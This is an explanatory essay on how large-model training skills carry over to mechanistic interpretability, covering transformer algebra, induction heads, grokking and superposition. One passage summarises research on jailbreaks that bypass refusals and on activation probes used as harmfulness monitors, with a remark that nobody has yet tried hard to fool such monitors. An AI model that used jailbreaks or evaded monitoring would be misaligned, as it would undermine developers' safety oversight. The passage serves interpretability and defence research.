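# How far large-model training skills transfer into mechanistic interpretability research

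## Training a large model and reverse-engineering one

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour through its weights and internal activity, not only its inputs and outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of weights, which are set by a training program. The program feeds text to the network, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, shifts every weight slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this across trillions of words. The finished network can write an essay or repair a program, but training doesn't produce an explanation of how it does so.

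Interpretability researchers try to work out that explanation afterwards. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, compares them to biologists studying what evolution has produced. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described almost all other machine learning as the exact opposite of his field, because its practitioners ask whether the output is good and leave the middle of the network alone.

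Still, both groups work on the same networks, mostly with the same software and chips, so it seems reasonable to expect a capabilities researcher (someone who has worked on making models perform better) to have a head start in interpretability. How big a head start depends on what the two jobs involve.

### What people who train models do

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an unusually frank record of training a large model. Hugging Face, which publishes open models and datasets, trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The run used 384 graphics processors (GPUs) for nearly a month.

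The team spent weeks running ablations before the launch. An ablation in this sense is a short training run that differs from a reference run in one respect. The team's standard version trained a 1-billion-weight model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight GPUs about a day and a half. A working day might therefore be spent choosing a question, editing a few lines of a settings file, launching the run, and comparing yesterday's results with the reference. For instance, the team had read that computer code should make up a quarter of the training text, but scores on English tests fell when they tried it. At 10 per cent the scores did not change, and they kept that share because they wanted a model that could program. They ran more than a hundred ablations, which together with debugging used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

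Within hours of the launch, throughput (tokens processed per second) collapsed. The engineers found that the shared storage system was evicting parts of the 24-terabyte dataset mid-run, so they copied the data onto disks inside each machine. The drops then got sharper. The engineers could reproduce them on any single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware, and eventually traced them to the dataloader, the program that feeds text to the chips, which was building an index that grew with the number of training steps. An older dataloader restored the speed but made the loss curve, the plot of the network's prediction error, noisier because it read long documents straight through, so one bad file could fill a whole batch. They reshuffled the data and relaunched.

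About a trillion tokens later, the team found a more serious fault. The loss was falling smoothly, but the model scored worse on tests than its 1.7-billion-weight predecessor had at the same stage. They had already tested nearly everything that differed between the two. The main remaining possible cause was tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer's weights across several GPUs. They trained a small model with and without it, and the split version did worse. They then found that the GPUs sharing a layer had all used the same random seed, which left their starting weights correlated. They fixed this with a few lines of code and restarted the run from the beginning.

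That search was good experimental science. The engineers tested one suspected cause by comparing two runs that differed only in that respect, and the result could have ruled it out. But they could stop once the scores recovered, without working out what the correlated weights did inside the network or why this slowed learning. An interpretability researcher might well start with those questions.

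Larger companies recruit for the same mixture. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, a job advertisement for the team that trains Claude, the duties run from hardware errors and monitoring dashboards to on-call shifts during launches, and the ideal candidate likes research and engineering about equally. Broken into parts, large-model training skills come to roughly this:

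- Distributed computing. Engineers split one model and its data across hundreds or thousands of chips and keep them all busy. The SmolLM3 team tuned its setup until the chips did useful arithmetic at about 30 per cent of their theoretical speed.
- Data pipelines. Someone has to select, filter, mix and shuffle the text, then deliver it on time. Hugging Face credits data curation with bigger gains than changes to a model's design usually bring.
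- Diagnosing unstable runs. This means reading a loss curve for noise and spikes, and deciding whether to wait, patch or restart.
- Choosing settings and predicting results from smaller runs. Training costs about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations for N weights and D tokens, or some 2 × 10²³ for SmolLM3, so nobody can afford to find good settings by trial at full size. Researchers fit scaling laws instead. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained small models on a range of budgets, noted for each budget which learning rates (the size of each shift in the weights) gave close to the lowest error, and found that the points lay near a straight line on logarithmic axes. Extending the line gives a starting value for the big run.
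- Comparing runs by score. Loss alone can mislead: a network trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages, because encyclopedia prose is easier to predict, without being more capable. Teams therefore also compare runs on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions, and need to know which of these are too noisy to trust early in training.
- Ablation runs. The discipline is to change one thing at a time and to know which changes are worth testing. (Interpretability researchers use "ablation" for something else, the removal of a part from a finished model.)

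### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The 1-billion-weight model from Hugging Face's ablations is a convenient size to describe.

Text enters the model as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each token position has a list of 2,048 numbers, called the residual stream, which at first encodes little more than which token is there. Each of the 16 layers then reads from the stream and adds to it. A layer consists of a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

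Attention heads move information between positions. Each of the 32 heads in a layer computes a "query" from the stream at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" from the stream at that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with all the keys, then adds a blend of the values to the current position's stream, giving more weight to values whose keys match best. In a sentence about Marie Curie, a head could copy information from the name to the word "she". A few weight matrices determine what each head matches and what it copies.

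The MLP works on each position separately. It contains 8,192 units, or neurons. Each one responds to some combination of the numbers in the stream, and the MLP adds the combined result back. So, apart from some rescaling along the way:

stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the 32 heads + output of the MLP

After the last layer, a final step turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the prediction. Since each layer only adds to the stream, the final stream is a sum of contributions from identifiable parts, and a researcher can study what each one added. In this small model, those parts include 512 heads and about 131,000 neurons.

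Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, including the residual stream. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out both, but, as Nanda told 80,000 Hours, nobody knows in advance what any of the numbers mean.

### From a question to a tested claim

On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda described the core of the field as taking a single checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, and understanding it, however long that takes. The researcher usually begins with a network that somebody else has finished training, so there may be no training run to manage. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, points out in the Latent Space podcast episode *The Utility of Interpretability* that the network may be small enough for a laptop.

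A project from Nanda's team shows how the work usually goes. Developers train models to refuse requests for hate speech or help with cybercrime, but users get around this with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make the model comply. The team wanted to know whether a jailbroken model still represents the request as harmful. This is hard to tell from the model's output, since it complies either way.

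The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect whether some information is present, in this case whether a prompt was harmful. They tested it on kinds of jailbreaks that were not in its training data, because a probe that works only on familiar jailbreaks is of little use. The probe still detected the harmful prompts. The information that the prompt was harmful was present in the earlier part of the network, and the jailbreak had disrupted its path from there to a refusal.

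When his interviewer mentioned a probe's 99.9 per cent detection rate, Nanda warned that people would be more impressed by it than they should be. The probe detects harmful prompts, not harmful intentions in the model, and few people have yet had the chance to try to fool such a monitor.

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. To establish that, a researcher has to change the activations and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Other projects start from the weights. Nanda trained a small network on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and worked out from its weights that it computed the sums using Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities.

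The engineer at Hugging Face could check a benchmark to see whether a change had helped. An interpretability researcher often has no such number and must decide what result would prove the explanation wrong. This difference is shrinking in some research. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards work that it can check on measurable stand-in tasks.

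### Feature, superposition, circuit, transfer

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually taken to be a direction in its activations. If a map gives each town's distance north and distance east, how far north-east a town lies depends on both numbers. Similarly, a feature may be spread over thousands of numbers. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude's activations that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and kept it switched on. Ameisen recalls that the model then brought the bridge into every answer, even to arithmetic questions. The team later realised that their label was slightly off, because the feature was closer to awe at the bridge's beauty.

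Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that partly overlap. Ameisen's illustration is five concepts in two neurons, arranged like the spokes of a wheel. If the spokes were roads leaving a town square, someone who walked one kilometre down the first road would also have moved 0.31 kilometres in the direction of each neighbouring road. An observer who knew only the walker's final position could ignore any reading under half a kilometre and still name the right road. This rule fails if the walker goes one kilometre in the first direction and then one in the third, because the readings for those two roads drop to 0.19 while the unused road between them reads 0.62. Superposition therefore works as long as few features are active together. It suits language because a model needs directions for many cities, colours and hours of the day, but only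 a few of them for any one sentence. Superposition also explains why single neurons in language models so rarely make sense.

A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. A staircase light with a switch at each end is an everyday analogy. Neither switch has an "on" position because the light depends on how the two settings combine, so a person could not find the rule by studying only one switch.

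Transfer is the effect that skill in one kind of work has on performance in another. A tennis player who takes up badminton already has quick feet and a sense of where the opponent will hit, but also has the habit of keeping a firm wrist, which is right for tennis and spoils badminton strokes. When an old habit makes new work worse, the effect is called negative transfer, and for a while the experienced player may do worse at that stroke than a beginner. Both kinds of transfer can occur in the same person at once, so whether training experience helps is a separate question for each skill listed above.

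### Three answers

One answer is that interpretability is a distinct craft. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, suggest that qualitative work may be more central to it than researchers are used to in other fields. Biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells in cancer research, many decades later. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has long wanted machine learning to resemble the natural sciences and put understanding first. *Zoom In* (2020), which he wrote with colleagues, was an early attempt to give such a science specific claims to test. If interpretability is a distinct craft, years of improving models' scores may do little to teach a person what is worth looking at inside them.

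Ameisen puts more weight on execution. He fine-tuned production models at Anthropic before he moved to interpretability, and he told Latent Space that having the idea is often not the hardest part. The most productive people he has seen find the quickest way to check an idea, run the experiment properly and interpret it correctly. He says they do just as well when they apply the same process in a completely different domain, and he attributes 90 per cent of the value to that process.

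The third answer is that large parts of interpretability have become training and infrastructure work. Anthropic says this in another job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*. Its researchers find features at scale by training sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a model's activations using only a few features at a time from a large learned set. The company likens this to pretraining, the main stage of building a language model, with very large jobs that must run stably across thousands of chips. It says engineering has become a bottleneck for the research, and it doesn't ask applicants for research experience.

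## Reading computations from weights with linear algebra

Reading an algorithm from a trained network's weights has less in common with running a training cluster than any other interpretability work does. It is mostly matrix multiplication. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) showed how to do it for attention heads, using transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLPs. The algebra below follows that paper.

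### Where a head attends and what it copies

Take one head and two token positions, the current position i and an earlier position j, and let xᵢ and xⱼ be the residual stream at each. A matrix W_Q turns xᵢ into the query, and a matrix W_K turns xⱼ into the key. To score the match, the head multiplies these two lists number by number and adds up the results. In matrix notation, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns:

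score = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

The right-hand side contains only the stream at two positions and one matrix between them, with no separate query or key. This matrix, the query-key product W_Qᵀ W_K, determines which positions the head attends to. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one.

The other two matrices handle the content. W_V produces the values, and W_O converts their weighted blend back to the size of the stream:

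output at i = W_O × (sum over j of Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ) = sum over j of Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The output-value product, W_O W_V, determines what an attention head copies from the positions it attends to. A researcher can study it separately from the query-key product. If she records the attention weights from one run and holds them fixed, the head's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and she can trace what each input contributed.

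Both products are large matrices of low rank, where rank is the number of independent directions in which a matrix can act. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64. W_Q and W_K are therefore 64 × 768, and their product is 768 × 768, with 589,824 entries. But everything that passes through the product is first reduced to 64 numbers, so its rank is at most 64. At least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions have no effect on the head's keys. Many heads can share one stream without much interference because each reads from a small part of it and writes to a small part of it.

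Training code never forms these products because using them takes more computation. Sending one stream vector through W_V and then W_O takes about 98,000 multiplications, while sending it through the combined matrix takes about 590,000. Standard code also stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one big output matrix. That's faster, but it makes it harder to see that the heads work independently and their outputs simply add. Elhage and colleagues expect that, in general, the fastest form of a computation is probably not the easiest for people to understand. Someone who has spent years writing the fast form has to learn to convert it back into one that's easier to understand.

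### Different weights, identical behaviour

A small example shows why interpreting W_Q and W_K separately is a bad idea. Suppose the stream and the head both have two dimensions, with xᵢ = (1, 2) and xⱼ = (3, 1). For any invertible matrix R, we can replace W_Q with R W_Q and W_K with R⁻ᵀ W_K, where R⁻ᵀ is the inverse of R with its rows and columns swapped. If the rows of R are (1, 1) and (0, 1), the rows of R⁻ᵀ are (1, 0) and (−1, 1).

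| | Original head | Altered head |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W_Q | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 1) |
| Rows of W_K | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (−2, 1) |
| Query | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Key | (6, 1) | (6, −5) |
| Score | 6 + 3 = 9 | 24 − 15 = 9 |
| Rows of W_Qᵀ W_K | (2, 1), (0, 1) | (2, 1), (0, 1) |

The score is the same for every input, because R cancels:

(R W_Q)ᵀ (R⁻ᵀ W_K) = W_Qᵀ Rᵀ R⁻ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

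If someone thought the second number in the key measured how plural a word is, they would find 1 in the original head and −5 in the altered one, even though the two heads do exactly the same thing. Only the product of W_Q and W_K has a fixed meaning, and the same is true of W_V and W_O. The residual stream's individual coordinates have no fixed meaning either, since rotating the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. MLP neurons are an exception because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Rotating them would change the output, so it at least makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to.

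A vector space doesn't necessarily come with a natural set of axes, a fact that Nanda and Smith put near the top of their list of things to learn in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*. An engineer can train GPT-2 small well without knowing this, because the loss and every benchmark score are the same for every change of basis R. It matters only to someone who wants to know which numbers to read in the trained model.

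### From matrices to words

In a model with a single layer of attention, the stream that a head reads contains little more than the token at that position. Multiplying the head's products by the matrices that convert tokens into stream vectors, and stream vectors into predictions, therefore gives two tables of token pairs. One lists how strongly each token attends to each earlier token, and the other lists how much attending to a token raises the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

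Elhage and colleagues searched these tables for their largest entries and found, among other things, a kind of mistake. A head that raises the scores of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one table links "keep" to the current word, the other links "keep" to the next word, and neither covers all three words. Reading the weights explains this error, which would just look odd from the model's outputs alone.

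Nobody can read billions of entries, so the researchers also needed summaries. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the second table, a positive eigenvalue roughly means that a group of tokens raise one another's scores, as they would if the head were copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying. Elhage and colleagues treat this as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

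### A circuit made of two heads

Suppose a model has read "fig stone nine fig". The obvious guess for the next word is "stone". A single layer of attention can't get there by matching, because a key in the first layer holds information only about its own token. From the second "fig", a head can find the first "fig" but not the word after it. Two heads in successive layers can do it:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies a record of the token there. The stream at "stone" now contains the word "stone" and also a record that "fig" came before.
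2. In the second layer, an induction head forms its query at the second "fig" from the word "fig", and its keys from the records that the previous-token head wrote. The key at "stone" matches, so the head attends to "stone".
3. The induction head's output-value product copies "stone", which raises the score of "stone" as the next word.

If the current word hasn't appeared before, the induction head attends to a marker at the start of the text and does nothing.

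A researcher can check this account against the weights by multiplying the induction head's query-key product by the previous-token head's output-value product. If the result is large for matrices of that size, the second head reads what the first one writes. If the result's eigenvalues are mostly positive, the second head is matching tokens with themselves. Elhage and colleagues found both. They then fed the model sequences of random tokens repeated three times, which resemble nothing in its training text, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Nanda said on the AXRP podcast that his former team at Anthropic had found induction heads in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion weights.

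The team also misapplied a shortcut for computing eigenvalues. The products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can swap the factors and work with a 64 × 64 matrix instead of a 50,000 × 50,000 one. The team used the same shortcut to compute the overall size of a matrix, where it isn't valid. The resulting diagram showed the induction heads reading from only one head in the first layer. The corrected version, added after publication, showed that two of the induction heads also read from another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The original diagram had looked sensible, and there was no benchmark score that would have dropped and exposed the error.

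MLPs hold two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, but the nonlinear step inside each one prevents researchers from simply multiplying its weight matrices together. Elhage and colleagues considered their lack of progress on MLPs the main weakness of their work.

### How far a network resembles a compiled program

Interpretability researchers often compare their work to reverse-engineering a binary, a program that a compiler has translated from readable source code into machine instructions. The binary lacks the source code's names and comments, so the reverse engineer has to work out what the program does from the instructions. Chris Olah made this comparison in 2021, in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said that if a binary that could classify images and translate text had turned up on the internet in 2012, everybody would have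 rushed to take it apart.

The induction circuit fits the comparison well because it amounts to a short procedure that someone could write as code. The comparison is weaker in other respects. A processor's manual gives the meaning of every instruction, but nobody has a manual for weights, and as the altered head showed, a single weight may have no meaning to look up. A program also keeps each variable at its own address, while in a network with superposition, reading one feature picks up traces of others.

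Approximation causes trouble even in very small networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks. One family has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 weights, ARC rescaled the neurons to get an equivalent network with tidier numbers, then derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights alone, very close to the measured rate. A network with 432 weights is right 95.3 per cent of the time, but ARC couldn't turn what it knew about the network into a good estimate of that accuracy. It could show that one neuron roughly tracks the largest number so far and that several others build on it. But the approximations became a serious problem as the neurons grew more complicated, and most of the remaining neurons had too many connections to separate out.

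The comparison holds best for a network that was never trained. In February 2025 the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle network that output 0 for almost every input, and invited people to find out what it did. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* recounts how a university senior named Alex solved it. He saw at once that all the weights were integers, so somebody must have built the network by hand. He worked out from the last two layers that it compared a 16-byte result with a stored one. He wrote code to merge redundant neurons, which cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, then ran constraint solvers on the rest for days without success.

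Alex then asked what sort of function a puzzle-setter would choose to prevent a brute-force search from working. A hash function was a natural candidate, since it scrambles its input irreversibly. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, which is typical of hash functions, and the network's internal values matched those of a hash function called MD5. Once he knew that, he found the hidden phrase by trying pairs of English words from a large list. He also traced an error in the network that its designers hadn't noticed. Nearly everything he did is ordinary work for someone who reverse-engineers software, and this network did contain a program to recover.

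### Networks chosen by somebody else

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, suspected that interpretability researchers mostly picked problems their methods were likely to solve. In February 2023 he published two small trained networks and challenged others to find the secret rule used to label each one's training data. He reports in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, though there were reservations about the second solution.

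In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) studied a network that sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. They first plotted the activity of a 200-neuron layer in two dimensions, where the points formed a V with one class gathered at the corner. They then generated the image that most activated each neuron. Many of these images looked like a "1", and many others looked like the negative of a "1". After some trial and error, this led them to the rule that an image's class depends on how closely it resembles one particular "1" or its negative. Finally, they intervened on the two groups of neurons to confirm that each did what they had claimed.

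The other network was a one-layer transformer that classified pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. According to their companion post on the transformer, the two researchers first tried attention patterns, query-key products, activation patching and switching off neurons, but none of these led to the solution. Then they froze every head's attention at its average and found that the network still labelled 92.7 per cent of pairs correctly, down from 98.6 per cent. With attention frozen, the computation before the MLP was a sum of output-value products applied to the two numbers. Only two directions in the residual stream mattered much, and the network answered "1" when the values along both passed a threshold.

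Casper had generated the labels with a short program involving square roots and the remainder on division by 8. The network had learned the shapes that this program draws on a 113 × 113 grid and filled in the gaps, but it had not learned the formulas. The solvers argued that they had explained most of what the network did, which was the goal, and that they didn't expect the original formula to improve their predictions of its behaviour. After reading their post, Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" but concluded pessimistically that if networks mostly interpolate between examples, researchers who expect to find neat programs inside them will often be disappointed. The solvers are right about this network, but Casper's objection still counts against comparing networks to compiled programs, since this network did not contain the source code behind its labels. A separate analysis,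 *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2*, describes the same network rather differently, so there is more than one reasonable account even of what it does.

The two solvers described themselves as "somewhat experienced researchers". Each challenge took them about 24 working hours, plus a few days for tests and writing, and their notebooks run without a GPU. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Heimersheim's affiliation as Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Casper says that several other people got stuck, but he doesn't say what they had worked on before. The challenges show that a person can do this work without running large training jobs, but there are too few solvers on record to tell whether experience of such jobs would have made it quicker.

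Training skill did play a part when the networks were larger. Casper and his colleagues followed up with a competition on a larger image classifier in which they had planted trojans, hidden responses to particular triggers. Contestants had to produce pictures that would help people recognise the triggers. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, Yun and colleagues set a new record in 2024 with a fine-tuned image generator. Fine-tuning an image generator is a modest training job.

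### What a training background supplies

Olah's advice in the 80,000 Hours interview describes fairly well what the successful solvers did. He recommended knowing an architecture well enough to ask of any behaviour, "How would I implement this?" Anyone who asks this about "fig stone nine fig" will soon see why one layer of attention isn't enough, and may well invent the previous-token head. He also told newcomers to spend a lot of time exploring models' internals and to learn some data visualisation, because averages and totals hide structure. An accuracy figure would never have revealed the V in Casper's image network, for example. He said ordinary machine learning and software engineering skills would help too.

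Someone who trains models already knows some of this. Nanda and Smith think the biggest difference from normal machine learning may be the need to understand every part of the architecture, and they suggest writing GPT-2 from scratch as an exercise. Someone who has built and debugged transformers can skip that exercise and will also know details that complicate the algebra. For example, many current models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so one query-key product no longer covers every pair of positions.

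Skill with tensor code is the other clear gain. Nanda and Smith warn that beginners run into trouble mainly when they multiply and rearrange tensors, the many-dimensional arrays that hold weights and activations. Heimersheim ended the write-up of the image challenge by thanking two friends for helping him "wrestle PyTorch indexing", a problem that a pretraining engineer would have solved quickly. Larger models also require proper tools. Elhage and colleagues relied on an internal library, Garcon, to access activations in models of any size. Two of the people who helped build it, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, also led work on Anthropic's training systems.

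Training large models gives much less practice in deciding which numbers deserve attention. Capabilities researchers have probably met changes of basis and eigenvalues in a course, but they have rarely had to ask whether a quantity stays the same under a change of basis, because the optimiser works without an answer. Training also doesn't teach them to guess which algorithm a network contains, as Alex did with the hash function after his solvers failed. The gap in mathematics is fairly small. Nanda and Smith wrote their guide because they think people wildly overestimate the core skills they need, and its linear algebra fits in half a page. Guessing improves mainly through what Olah called "practice, practice, practice" on networks small enough to analyse completely.

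## What studies of very small models require

Networks small enough to analyse completely are hard to find ready-made, so researchers usually train their own. A toy model is a very small network trained on a simple task to study one phenomenon in full. The researcher has to choose its data, optimiser and settings, so a capabilities researcher ought to have an advantage. Two well-known studies, one about arithmetic and one about how networks store features, give a fair idea of how large that advantage is.

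### A network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means that sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network reads three tokens (two numbers and an equals sign) and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 neurons, for a total of roughly 226,000 weights. SmolLM3 has about 13,000 times as many.

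There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Training lasted 40,000 steps, and each step used all the training questions. They also used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss.

The network had memorised its training questions by about step 1,400. For thousands of steps after that, it did worse than random guessing on the test questions because it confidently gave wrong answers. Then, at around step 10,000, its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100 per cent, although it had seen no new data. Researchers at OpenAI first reported this delayed jump from memorising to generalising, known as grokking, in 2022. In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, an interview on The Inside View podcast,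 Nanda repeats a story that the researchers found it by leaving a failed run going over a weekend, though he doesn't know whether it is true.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda worked out from the weights that the network represents numbers as angles. The method is easier to follow with a modulus of 7, where each unit is a seventh of a turn. Adding 3 and 5 means turning three sevenths of the way round a circle and then another five sevenths. The total is eight sevenths, which ends at the same point as one seventh, so the answer is 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7.

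To score a candidate answer c, turn back by c sevenths and measure how close that comes to the starting point. The cosine does this, since it equals 1 at the starting point and less everywhere else:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(3+5−c)/7) | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Same, at double speed | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
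| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The correct answer, 1, scores highest in every row. Its lead is only 0.38 in the first row, but adding a second set of rotations at double speed widens it to 1.60. With 113 candidates, one speed leaves almost no margin. An answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 at one of the speeds the network uses, but −0.990 at another. The trained network adds up the scores at five speeds, or frequencies, and only the correct answer scores well at all of them.

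The weights carry this out in three steps, where w is the angle per unit at a given frequency:

1. The embedding, the table that turns tokens into stream vectors, supplies the cosine and sine of each number's angle. The network doesn't have to learn trigonometry for this. As Nanda told The Inside View, it only has to memorise 113 values.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply the values for a by the values for b, which gives cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar formula gives the sine. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, this is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, the cosine of one seventh of a turn.
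3. The output weights combine these into cos(w(a+b−c)) for every c and add up the frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by using a Fourier transform to split the network's scores into waves of different frequencies, then deleting some of them. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except those five cut it by 70 per cent. They also found ten directions in the MLP's output, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, that should carry the whole answer. Deleting these raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer equal odds. The account fits single neurons less well, since only 433 of the 512 mostly follow one frequency.

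Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier saved copies of the network. They measured how well each copy did with only the five frequencies and without them. The rotation circuit had been growing since about step 1,400, while the test score stayed poor. The score jumped only at about step 9,400, when weight decay began removing the memorised answers. This is a convincing account of one network, but it doesn't predict when a jump will come, and the researchers had to understand the finished algorithm before they could measure its growth. Nanda accepted both criticisms on the AXRP podcast.

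### The training knowledge that mattered

Grokking appears only within a fairly narrow range of settings. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network memorised the training data and never generalised. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. The amount of data mattered just as much. Trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the questions, the network still hadn't generalised after 40,000 steps. With 60 per cent or more, it generalised without the delay that defines grokking. For modulus 53, the original weight decay was too weak, and the researchers had to raise it fivefold.

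Someone who has tuned many training runs would probably find that range sooner. They would also recognise some of the problems, such as the sudden loss spikes in the two-layer networks, which the team could reproduce in a one-layer network by calculating the loss at lower numerical precision. They would know to repeat the experiment with other random seeds, too. Four more seeds gave the same algorithm with a different set of three or four frequencies each time, so the particular frequencies in the first network are not important.

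This work didn't require the rest of a pretraining engineer's skills, because the whole dataset fits in a single batch and there is no pipeline to build or cluster to keep busy. Looking for more data, an engineer's normal response to a bad test score, would even have done harm. When Nanda's team trained a network on an endless supply of fresh five-digit sums, grokking did not occur. It reappeared when they restricted the network to 700 examples.

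The key idea didn't come from training experience either. Tom Lieberum, a co-author, had reduced the transformer to one layer, removed its usual normalisation step, and noticed that its internal values rose and fell in regular waves. Anyone with the right mathematical training would think of a Fourier transform on seeing such waves, and Nanda has a mathematics degree. Even so, he told AXRP that he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood them, then spent another week or two refining the account. He doesn't think it took unique inspiration, since a DeepMind researcher independently came up with the same algorithm. According to the paper, the investigation would never have happened without Chris Olah's mentoring at Anthropic.

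Even skilled researchers can misinterpret a tiny network, and the same approach may have failed on a harder task. In a follow-up with Bilal Chughtai, Nanda extended the algorithm to other operations, such as combining rearrangements of five objects. By the time The Inside View interviewed Nanda in 2023, other researchers had argued that his and Chughtai's explanation was wrong. Nanda hadn't yet read the rebuttal closely, but he said they might be right.

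### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition is difficult to study in a real language model because nobody has a list of the features that the model is supposed to be storing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got around this by inventing the features themselves. Their input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover it:

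h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned constants called biases. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number it stores and their arrangement depend on sparsity. When every feature is always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stores all five in a pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart.

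The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between directions. If every direction has length one, a feature overlaps with itself by 1, with its two neighbours by cos 72° = 0.31, and with the two features further round by cos 144° = −0.81. Suppose that feature 1 is fully active and the others are off:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
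| WᵀWx | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| After ReLU, with longer directions and a bias of −0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU removes the two large errors without any bias, because they are negative. Removing the two small ones takes a negative bias, which also reduces feature 1, so the network has to make every direction longer to compensate. In the last row the directions are 20 per cent longer, which raises every overlap by about 45 per cent. Recovery is then perfect for this input but worse for weak ones. A feature with a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 comes out as zero. The pentagons that Elhage's team trained are a compromise, with only a slight negative bias.

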